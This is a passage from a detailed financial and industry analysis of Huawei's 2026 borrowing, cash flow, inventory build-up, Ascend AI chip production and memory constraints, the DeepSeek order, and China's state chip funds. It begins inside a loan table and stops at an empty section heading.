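| September 2018 | $1.5 billion | – | 5 years | 10 banks, 7 of them international | Below the July 2019 five-year price |
| December 2018 or January 2019 | 14 billion | Onshore yuan | – | 5 Chinese banks | – |
| July 2019 | HK$11.7 billion | Hong Kong dollars | 5 and 7 years | 5 Chinese banks | 130 and 160 bp over the Hong Kong interbank rate, all-in |
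| October 2019 to March 2021 | 23 billion | Onshore yuan | 3 and 5 years where reported | Bonds | 2.8–3.4% offered in April 2020 |
| 2020 | HK$11.8 billion | Hong Kong dollars | – | – | – |
| January 2022 to July 2024 (notes outstanding in spring 2025) | 24 billion | Onshore yuan | 3 to 10 years | Bonds | 2.48–3.45% |
| March to April 2025 | 24 billion | Onshore yuan | 2 to 9 months | Short-term notes | 1.52–1.76% |
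| December 2025 | 350 million | Malaysian ringgit | – | AmBank, to the Malaysian subsidiary | – |

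## Huawei's accounts for the first half of 2026: why it needed cash

Huawei made a profit in the first half of 2026, but its operating cash flow was minus 39.9 billion yuan, meaning its ordinary business used that much more cash than it brought in. Revenue rose 9.55% to 467.82 billion yuan, while net profit fell 36% to 23.81 billion. Huawei published these figures on 31 August, seven weeks before news of the loan, and they are the best available evidence of why it wanted to borrow.

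News outlets reported two different profit figures, both correct. Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) gave 23.81 billion yuan, the profit of the whole group, including subsidiaries that Huawei only partly owns. TechNode's *Huawei's H1 revenue rises 9.6% as R&D spending hits RMB121.4 billion* (2026) and Caixin Global gave 23.43 billion, the profit belonging to the parent company. The difference, about 0.38 billion, belongs to the subsidiaries' other shareholders. Profit belonging to the parent company fell 36.8%.

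### Why profit fell

Research spending rose 25.2% to 121.38 billion yuan, or 25.9% of revenue. 杠杆财经's *上半年研发投入1213亿再创新高！华为赌未来，利润先靠边？* (2026) attributes the fall in profit to this increase rather than to a weaker core business. The figures largely support that view. If research spending had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been about 15 billion yuan lower, and operating profit would have risen by about 3 billion instead of falling by 12 billion.

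But Huawei's products also became less profitable. In *华为2026年上半年钱花哪了？*, an analysis for the Chinese business magazine Caijing, 周 and 吴 (2026) calculated that the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells, fell from 47.47% to 46.11%. Each extra 100 yuan of revenue came with about 68 yuan of direct costs, compared with an average of 54 yuan across all sales. The lower margin cost Huawei about 6.4 billion yuan, less than half as much as the faster growth in research spending. Administrative costs rose by 24%, and other income, which includes government grants, fell by 4.4 billion yuan.

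Operating profit fell from 44.8 to 32.8 billion yuan, which probably understates how much the core business weakened. Revenue plus other income, minus the main categories of cost, fell by nearly half, from 52.2 to 27.4 billion. Smaller items, such as investment gains, write-downs and sales taxes, improved by about 12.8 billion, offsetting about half of that fall. Press reports do not itemise them, so it is unclear whether the improvement will last. Huawei's tax bill also rose, from about 17% of pre-tax profit a year earlier to 27.5%, so net profit fell more steeply than operating profit.

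### How a profitable company runs short of cash

Suppose a phone maker buys parts for 100 million yuan, uses 60 million worth in phones, and sells those phones for 90 million. Ignoring other costs, its profit is 30 million, because accountants subtract only the cost of the parts in the phones it sold. But it has paid out 100 million and received 90 million, so it has 10 million less cash. The other 40 million worth of parts is in its warehouse and counts as inventory, an asset.

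Huawei's inventories rose by 82.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, from 195.0 billion to 277.5 billion. Subtracting that increase from its net profit of 23.8 billion gives an outflow of about 59 billion. The reported outflow was about 19 billion smaller, because net profit is calculated after deducting costs that use no cash at the time, such as wear on machines, and because a company can delay paying some of its bills.

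Operating cash flow had been positive a year earlier, at 31.2 billion yuan. Higher payments for purchases account for almost all of the change. Payments for goods and services rose by 110.9 billion, or 35%, to 425.2 billion, according to figures 李 collected from the report. Cash from customers rose by only about 39 billion, to 526.5 billion. The money customers owed Huawei fell slightly, so there is no sign that they had begun to pay late.

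### How Huawei covered the outflow

Huawei's cash balance still rose because the company sold investments and borrowed. The table uses the amounts 李 lists, except in the two "other" rows, which are calculated remainders. It excludes exchange-rate effects.

| First half of 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | −39.9 |
| Sales of financial investments, minus purchases | +66.7 |
| Other investment, probably mostly buildings and equipment | −18.4 |
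| New loans, minus repayments | +56.7 |
| New bonds, minus repayments | +0.3 |
| Profit distributed to shareholders | −74.7 |
| Other financing | +16.7 |
| Change in cash | +7.4 |
| Cash at the end of June | 154.9 |

The largest outflow was the profit distribution, most of which went to employees who hold shares. It exceeded Huawei's net profit for 2025 and was nearly twice the operating outflow. The money from selling investments would have covered the operating outflow and the other investment with 8 billion yuan to spare, so in that sense Huawei borrowed as much to pay its shareholders as to buy parts.

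Employees may have returned some of that money to Huawei by buying new shares. Distributions exceeded profit by about 51 billion yuan, but shareholders' equity fell by only 27 billion. Share purchases would explain part of the difference and also the 16.7 billion of other financing. This is an inference, because the press accounts do not give the source of either amount.

Most of the new debt was short-term. Bank loans with terms of up to a year rose from 10 million yuan to 56.0 billion, according to 周 and 吴. Long-term loans stood at 201.0 billion. Neither figure includes bonds, so they do not add up to Huawei's total debt. Huawei's *Debt and Liquidity Summary* puts total debt at 239.3 billion at the end of 2025. Adding the new loans and bonds and subtracting repayments gives an estimate of 296 billion for the end of June.

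Huawei measures its financial cushion as net cash, which is cash and short-term investments minus total borrowings. Net cash was about 122 billion yuan at the end of 2025. By June, cash and short-term investments had probably fallen to about 300 billion, leaving net cash close to zero. This estimate could be wrong by several billion because it combines figures from two sets of accounts. Part of the fall may be seasonal, since Huawei distributed 81.9 billion in the first half of 2025, even more than in the same period of 2026. However, its business was bringing in cash in the first half of 2025.

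Finance costs nearly doubled, from 2.74 to 5.26 billion yuan. Even if Huawei had borrowed all 57 billion yuan of the new debt on the first day, six months' interest at 2% would be less than 0.6 billion, so the debt can explain only a small part of the increase. Exchange-rate losses are a likely cause, since the yuan rose during 2026 and Chinese companies usually report such losses under finance costs, but this cannot be confirmed from the available figures. Operating profit before finance costs was still about seven times those costs.

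### Memory prices and the stockpile

Demand from AI data centres has driven up the price of memory chips. Reuters reported that this had made Huawei's consumer business, which includes phones, less profitable. A source close to the company told Yicai Global that memory prices and research spending had lowered the group's profit. According to 杠杆财经, Huawei absorbed some of the cost by not raising phone prices when other makers did. That may have changed since, as TechNode carried a report on 1 September that Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor were raising phone prices in China.

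It is unclear how much of the 6.4 billion yuan lost to the lower gross margin was due to memory prices. Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%* (2026) also lists a changing product mix as a cause. If Huawei sold relatively more of its less profitable products, the margin would have fallen even if memory prices had been stable.

Rising memory prices use up Huawei's cash before they reduce its profit, because it pays for memory soon after buying it but deducts the cost from profit only when it sells the product containing it. At the start of the year, it held inventories equal to about 140 days of product costs at the first-half rate, so many of the phones and servers it sold by June probably contained memory bought at earlier, lower prices. The effect on profit may be larger in the second half. Huawei said that its first-half results matched its forecasts but that its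 full-year outlook was under review, partly because of input costs.

Higher prices also mean that the stockpile grew less in quantity than in value. If the price of a chip doubles, a company that replaces every chip it uses will eventually report inventory worth twice as much without owning any more chips. Huawei's report does not show how much of the increase came from higher prices and how much from larger quantities.

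The accounts do not divide the inventories into raw materials, unfinished products and finished goods, so some of the increase could be products that Huawei failed to sell. 周 and 吴 consider deliberate stockpiling more likely, because a company with unsold goods would not normally increase its payments to suppliers by 35%. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a company that made too many phones would also have paid for their parts. But Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 19% in the second quarter while the whole market shrank by 4%, which makes a large stock of unsold phones unlikely.

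The size of the increase also suggests that Huawei chose to build up its inventories. They grew twice as much in the first half of 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined, while revenue grew by less than 10%.

Other Chinese hardware companies did the same. Inventories at Transsion, which mainly makes phones, rose 94.5% in the first nine months of 2026, according to 凤凰网财经's *传音控股三季度营收降27.45%、扣非净利降47.72%，经营现金流净流出98.73亿元* (2026). Its operating cash flow went from an inflow of 3.3 billion yuan to an outflow of 9.9 billion. Transsion attributed the change mainly to stocking up as memory prices rose. It too reduced its investments and took out more short-term loans.

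张 (2026) reported in *中兴通讯Q3净利润增394.46%，前三季度扣非净利仍下滑27.46%* that the telecoms equipment maker ZTE increased its inventories by 56.6% over the same nine months. Its operating cash flow fell by 60% but stayed positive. The amount ZTE owed its suppliers grew by more than half, so they in effect financed much of the stockpile.

These comparisons make memory a likely reason for Huawei's purchases, but they weaken the case that the purchases were for AI chips. Transsion built up its stock in much the same way without an AI chip business like Huawei's, and Huawei's inventories grew by a smaller percentage than either company's, although over a shorter period. Huawei may still have been stocking parts for its Ascend processors. Caijing's analysis forecast large shipments of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, in the second half of the year, and Huawei would have needed to buy parts for these beforehand.

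The accounts do not report AI chips separately, so they cannot settle the question. Huawei said only that revenue grew in all its businesses. UDLAP's *Huawei, with an eye on self-reliance, ploughs 25% of revenue into R&D*, a Mexican university's digest of a South China Morning Post article, credits phones and AI processors with supporting the growth but gives no amount for either.

### How large the loan is for Huawei

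The 15 billion yuan loan is modest for a company of Huawei's size. It would pay for about 22 days of research or six days of purchases at the rate Huawei spent in the first half of 2026.

| Compared with | Billion yuan | Loan as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for goods and services, first half | 425.2 | 4% |
| Total borrowing, end of June (estimate) | 296 | 5% |
| Cash, end of June | 154.9 | 10% |
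| Research spending, first half | 121.4 | 12% |
| Increase in inventories, first half | 82.5 | 18% |
| Profit distributed, first half | 74.7 | 20% |
| Short-term bank loans, end of June | 56.0 | 27% |
| Operating cash outflow, first half | 39.9 | 38% |

The loan could not have paid for the stockpile, which Huawei had already financed by June. If it kept buying at the same rate in the second half, 15 billion yuan would cover about ten weeks of its operating cash outflow.

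### Strained company or deliberate stockpile?

These figures could mean that Huawei was under financial strain. Its profit fell for the second year in a row, its business used up cash, and it sold investments and took out tens of billions of yuan in short-term loans. Total liabilities rose from 55.0% to 58.3% of assets.

Huawei raised its research spending by a quarter and distributed 74.7 billion yuan in profits, whereas a company struggling to pay its bills would normally cut research and stop distributing profits. Cutting the distribution by one-fifth would have provided about as much money as the loan, though this may be hard to do, because employees expect the distributions as part of their earnings, and 周 and 吴 describe them as rigid. Huawei also had 2.8 times as much cash as short-term bank loans, and other investments it could sell. Its financial cushion did shrink quickly, but there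 is little evidence that Huawei was close to running out of money.

The other reading is that Huawei deliberately built up stock while parts were available and financed it with cheap long-term borrowing. The surge in purchases, the strong phone sales and the similar behaviour of Transsion and ZTE all suggest that the stockpiling was deliberate. But before July, Huawei paid for the stock by selling investments and taking loans of up to a year, rather than by borrowing long-term.

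A seven-year loan is also an odd way to pay for parts. Huawei's inventories at the end of June equalled about 200 days of product costs, so it should recover most of the money within a year if it sells the products as planned. A long-term loan makes more sense if Huawei intends to keep a larger stock permanently. That is plausible, since its inventories stayed high for years after the US sanctions, but it has not announced such a plan.

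It would be better to use the October loan to replace short-term debt. Huawei's 56 billion yuan of short-term bank loans falls due by June 2027. If its warehouses are still full then, Huawei will have to renew those loans at whatever rate banks ask, or sell more of its investments. The October loan could repay about a quarter of them, postponing that part of the debt, probably until 2033 if the principal is due at the end of the term.

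## Ascend chips and the DeepSeek order: what the money can buy

If Huawei spends the October loan on AI chips, much of the money will go to the companies that make the silicon and memory and help package them into finished chips. Huawei counts its own design work as research spending.

### From silicon to server

A foundry prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, on a 7-nanometre process that fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Nvidia's newest chip has 224 million in the same area, according to a detailed 2026 comparison of the two companies by the research group Epoch AI. US export controls keep the machines for finer printing out of China.

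A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so yield falls steeply with size. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from each wafer.

A packaging company then mounts the two dies and the memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. A failure at this stage wastes good dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

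Finally, Huawei puts the chips into servers and links the servers into clusters. It relies on this step more than Nvidia does because each of its chips is weaker. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to join 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. The chip counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once, while data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows the system.

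### The chips of late 2026

The table gives computing speed in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for the four-bit numbers (FP4) that AI models increasingly use. A dash means the chip does not support FP4. Bandwidth is how fast data moves from the memory to the processor.

| Chip | FP4 speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | – | 128 | 3.2 | On sale since 2025 |
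| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | In mass production since spring 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 144 (a 96 GB version also exists) | 4 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | – | 80 | 3.35 | On sale since 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | On sale |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 288 | 22 | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

The 950DT reaches one petaflop on eight-bit numbers, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in single-chip performance.

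The two versions of the 950 have the same processor dies but different memory. To answer a question, a chip running an AI model first processes the whole question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model from memory for each piece. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT for the second stage and for training. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph showing the memory too far from the processor for HBM suggest something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones.

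Most of these specifications come from a roadmap that Huawei presented in September 2025 and has followed fairly well so far. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 (Forrester, *Huawei Connect 2025*), and customers received samples in January. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that mass production would begin in April, while Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) put the start in March. There is still no public confirmation of large 950DT deliveries.

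The full Atlas 950 SuperPoD was also due in the fourth quarter. 杠杆财经 reported that Huawei exhibited a 1,024-chip version in July. The full design consists of eight such blocks, so the exhibit did not test the links between them, which are the hardest part of the network.

Huawei has since split its next-generation Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the launch of one, the 960DT, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The other, the 960R, is due in the third quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT should have 288 GB of memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. These are plans, and an earlier launch does not mean that Huawei can make more chips.

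### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI calculated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would be enough for.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
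| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the total is therefore Huawei's own target for the 950PR, which two insiders gave RTHK in March, not a measure of what its suppliers delivered. The smuggling figures are based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and Epoch AI itself calls them highly speculative. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips supports the total.

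In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, the newer estimate of 1.5 million chips would require 3 million dies. Either Huawei raised its target considerably over the winter, which the 950's smaller dies would have made easier, or the newer estimate is too high.

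The 2025 figure is less certain than it looks. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 units, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's number, but Epoch AI draws on other analysts for the Huawei volumes in its chip sales data, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

Huawei is much further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million Ascends equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

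Public yield figures are old and inconsistent. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year before, which made the production line profitable for the first time, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. A few months later the securities firm Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If defects are equally common on the 950's wafers, its smaller dies should yield about 48% to 58%. SMIC's newer process may have more defects, which would lower this calculated range.

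Even with poor yields, SMIC probably has enough advanced capacity. It would need about 7,000 wafers a month to make every die for the 1.5 million chips, assuming the lower yields above and one package in five failing. Analysts expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reached a similar conclusion in 2025, allowing up to 20,000 wafers a month for a much larger number of dies.

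Huawei cannot use all of that capacity for AI chips. Its phone chips need the same kind of wafers, and so does its rival Cambricon, which aimed to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that SMIC's factories as a whole were about 94% full in the second quarter and that the company planned to raise prices. Much of the demand was for simpler chips that support AI systems, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how full the advanced lines were.

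### The shortage of memory

HBM is much scarcer. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks abroad in late 2024, just before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. From then on, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories and smugglers.

Chinese HBM production is growing from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI put CXMT's production at 5,000 HBM wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so most of the 2026 increase will reach customers in 2027. CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, a more recent type, and plans a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, are testing HBM3E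 from CXMT and will compete with Huawei for the supply.

### Nvidia's limits and Huawei's customers

Huawei has so many customers partly because US rules largely forbid Nvidia from selling its AI chips to China without permission. In 2024, before the limits tightened, Nvidia sold China an estimated one million H20s, a weaker model it was allowed to export, according to IEEE ComSoc. Analysts now expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to a Tom's Hardware headline.

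Many buyers would still prefer Nvidia, especially for training. Huawei's software is less mature, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI developers continue to use Nvidia's chips when they can get them. To change this, Huawei promised in 2025 to spend 15 billion yuan a year for five years on open-source computing and support for developers. The October loan would cover one year of that programme. RTHK's sources were happier with the 950PR than with its predecessors because it works better with programs written for Nvidia, and they said ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. But if the US government let Nvidia sell better chips in China, Huawei could lose customers well before its seven-year loan falls due.

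Huawei currently has more demand than it can meet, even in China. In September 2026 Eric Xu, who has since become acting chairman, gave this lack of capacity as the reason for not expanding fully abroad, according to Ganglani. The planned overseas cloud service is consistent with this, since it could run on a small number of chips.

Huawei has an interest in making its chips sound popular, but prices support Xu's account. The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, WDEZ reported in September. Some of the increase reflects higher memory prices rather than unmet demand, but Huawei could hardly have passed on that cost if customers had good alternatives.

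### DeepSeek's planned order

Bloomberg reported in early September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian translation of the report. DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and Huawei had no immediate comment. The installation was still a plan in September, as TechNode stressed in *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). No later report confirms that chips have arrived.

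Huawei may need more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order. One source said that shortages of parts such as advanced memory would limit 2026 production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000. DeepSeek's order would take half of those, and Huawei has other customers to supply. DeepSeek would buy more of Huawei's best chips if it could. The 960DT may be on sale by the time the last chips arrive, so the order could well change.

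DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei markets the 950DT for both. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

The 950DT is better suited to running models. The order is worth $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), citing a Taiwanese report. Per dollar, a 950DT at that price provides about 25% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B300 at $40,000, but only about two-fifths of the computing speed. Epoch AI assumes a price nearer $20,000, at which the two chips provide equal bandwidth per dollar.

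DeepSeek's order is estimated at about 17 billion yuan, slightly more than Huawei's loan, but the chips should cost Huawei less than that to make. Who finances production depends on when DeepSeek pays. A large deposit would cover some of the memory and wafers, while payment on delivery would leave Huawei to fund them for months. The payment terms are not public, and DeepSeek was itself trying to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure.

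### How many chips the loan could pay for

The number of chips the loan could fund equals the loan amount times the share Huawei spends on production, divided by the cost of making one chip. Huawei does not publish that cost, so the estimate below adds up the component costs for a 950DT.

Memory is the largest item. Epoch AI used $14 to $17 per gigabyte of HBM in its study of what Nvidia's B200 costs to make. The low case uses $14 per gigabyte and the 96 GB version of the 950DT. The high case uses the 144 GB version and $51 per gigabyte, three times Epoch AI's upper price, because TrendForce's sources say that HBM from irregular channels typically costs Chinese buyers several times what others pay.

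SMIC's wafer price is unknown, so both cases base the cost of the dies on $17,000 per wafer, Epoch AI's estimate for one of Nvidia's. A wafer holds about 143 dies of the 950's size, and the yields are the 58% and 48% calculated above. The packaging and testing costs are assumptions. The last item covers the one package in five that fails.

| Cost of one working 950DT | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
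| Memory | $1,344 | $7,344 |
| Two processor dies | $413 | $490 |
| Packaging and testing (assumed) | $500 | $1,500 |
| Failed packages | $564 | $2,334 |
| Total | $2,821 | $11,668 |

If SMIC doubled its wafer price, the total cost of a chip would not rise much, because the dies are a small part of it. The price of memory matters far more. The high case is plausible for chips with smuggled HBM but not for the whole Ascend line. At $11,700 each, 1.5 million chips would cost $17.6 billion, well above the $12 billion or so that Huawei expected in the spring to earn from AI chips in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters. The typical cost is probably closer to the low case, though the recent rise in memory prices will have pushed it up.

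The next table divides the $2.25 billion loan by the rounded costs of $2,800 and $11,700. The share that Huawei will spend on production is unknown, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of loan spent on production | Chips at low cost | Chips at high cost | Compared with 1.5 million chips a year | Compared with DeepSeek's 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 804,000 | 192,000 | 13–54% | 1.2–5.0 times |
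| 50% | 402,000 | 96,000 | 6–27% | 0.6–2.5 times |
| 25% | 201,000 | 48,000 | 3–13% | 0.3–1.3 times |

Making DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would take between 20% and 83% of the loan. A customer could buy about 141,000 chips with the full loan amount at the selling price of $16,000 each, but Huawei could make more than that because each chip costs less to make than to buy.

The calculation leaves out spending on servers, network equipment and research, which would reduce the number of chips the loan could fund. But Huawei gets its money back when it sells the chips, so if it does not have to repay the principal until 2033, it could use the same 15 billion yuan for one batch after another.

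### Would more money mean more chips?

At the low cost, the whole loan would pay for 804,000 of the 950DT, two and a half times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could not get enough HBM for them, which is the main reason to doubt that the loan will raise output much in the near term. The people who described DeepSeek's order blamed parts and production capacity for the delay, and Xu also spoke of capacity. Huawei's decision to give the 950PR slower memory also suggests a shortage of HBM, since Huawei would have had little reason to accept the loss of speed if it could simply buy more.

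Huawei could already afford whatever memory was available, since its cash at the end of June was ten times the loan. HBM wafers take five months to become finished Ascend chips, so wafers started with the October loan would not yield any before March 2027.

Yet money has raised Huawei's output before. At $15 per gigabyte, its share of the HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024 would have cost about $2.5 billion, slightly more than the October loan. Without that memory, Huawei would have been able to make far fewer chips in 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI, it also obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, in breach of US controls. Buying early worked because foreign suppliers still had parts to sell. Huawei can no longer buy HBM openly from them, so it would have to build a new stockpile from Chinese memory, which is scarce, or smuggled memory, which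 costs several times as much.

Huawei could instead pay Chinese suppliers in advance to reserve a larger share of their output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as rivals buy more. By its figures, each extra percentage point in 2026 would be enough for about 2,800 chips. But Huawei would mostly be taking supply from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, and China as a whole would have no more AI chips than before. There is no public evidence that Huawei has made such a deal, although the rise in its inventories and payments to suppliers is consistent with one.

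Increasing the total supply requires building factories. Huawei is expanding its own chip plants and has launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, according to The Decoder. A seven-year loan suits such slow investments, but $2.25 billion is small for the industry. SMIC and CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and they have other sources of capital, including the state and the stock market.

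Money can also buy some production capacity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that US controls on chipmaking tools make large-scale production more expensive for China. A company can pay to partly get round these controls, for example by using more steps to print the same pattern or by accepting more failed dies. But no sum available to Huawei would quickly provide the most advanced printing machines, which China cannot import and probably will not be able to build before the 2030s.

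Scarcity also raises Huawei's costs. If the memory for each chip goes from $1,500 to $3,000, Huawei would need another $480 million, more than a fifth of the loan, to make the same 320,000 chips. Much of the loan could therefore go to higher prices without increasing output.

The loan is more likely to help from 2027, if CXMT expands as planned. More memory would then be available, though Huawei would compete with other chip designers for it. Huawei would also need cash to buy the memory months before its customers paid for the finished chips.

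## State money for Chinese chips: is the loan a subsidy?

China supports its chip companies by buying their shares, giving them grants, cutting their taxes and lending to them cheaply. A bank loan contains a subsidy only if it costs the borrower less than a loan at market rates. Huawei has to repay the whole 15 billion yuan, so any subsidy in this loan is limited to a lower interest rate or credit that other banks would have refused.

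### Big Fund III

China's best-known chip programme, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", buys shares. It began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, and a second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion, according to Liu and Ma's *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund* (2024). Big Fund III, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined and about 23 times Huawei's loan.

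The table combines the banks' contributions with the shareholdings in TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). The amounts for the ministry, China Development Bank and the other shareholders are calculated from their shares.

| Shareholder | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 60 | 17.4% |
| China Development Bank's investment arm | 36 | 10.5% |
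| ICBC, Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China | 21.5 each | 6.25% each |
| Bank of Communications | 20 | 5.8% |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 8 | 2.3% |
| Eleven others | 134 | 39.0% |

The three banks named as Huawei's lenders together own 18.75% of the fund, more than the Ministry of Finance does. In its *Announcement on External Investment*, Bank of China linked its purchase to "the nation's major decision on the development of the IC [chip] industry". This is good evidence that policy influences where the big state banks put their money, but weaker evidence about what they charge Huawei, because a bank can follow policy in choosing its customers and still charge them a normal interest rate.

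Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan is a commitment, and the banks have ten years to pay their part. The fund has invested slowly. Until the start of 2026, it had bought stakes in chip companies only through smaller funds that it backs, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026). One of these is a 60 billion yuan AI fund, which Big Fund III controls jointly with a Shanghai state asset manager, as The Standard reported in *60b yuan AI giant up and running*.

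By August 2026 the fund's known investments were mainly in packaging, chipmaking equipment and materials, and AI chips, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). The fund's equipment arm put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which develops machines for stacking and bonding HBM. It also became a shareholder in a company that controls Compart, a Singapore-based maker of gas-flow parts for chipmaking machines, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026). The fund has also invested in TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin, which design AI chips and so could compete with Huawei.

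In October one of Big Fund III's investment vehicles took 15% of a company that Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, set up to build a plant in Wuxi for specialised chips. The company's registered capital is $4.17 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元* (2026), so the stake should cost about $625 million, or 4.2 billion yuan, more than nine times the investment in Tuojing Jianke. The Hua Hong deal suggests that TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, was premature in concluding that the fund had stopped funding factories for older types of chip.

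In June 2026, the Big Fund also became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, which makes the Ascend dies. SMIC issued 40.6 billion yuan of new shares to buy the 49% of a Beijing factory subsidiary it did not own, and the Big Fund was one of the sellers, according to Cao's *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026). The fund exchanged its stake in the subsidiary for SMIC shares, so SMIC gained full ownership but no new cash.

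None of these investments is in Huawei. The fund could hardly buy shares in the parent company, since Huawei says only employees can hold them. It could invest in a subsidiary, but its known deals help Huawei only indirectly, by strengthening possible suppliers. That help may still matter more than the loan, because machines for stacking HBM could eventually ease Huawei's HBM shortage, and cash alone would do little to relieve it.

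Other state investors are copying the model. Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, launched a 10 billion yuan fund for the chip industry in July 2026, according to TrendForce. The state insurer China Life was planning a $737 million chip fund, Feng reported in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (2026).

### Cheap money for technology loans

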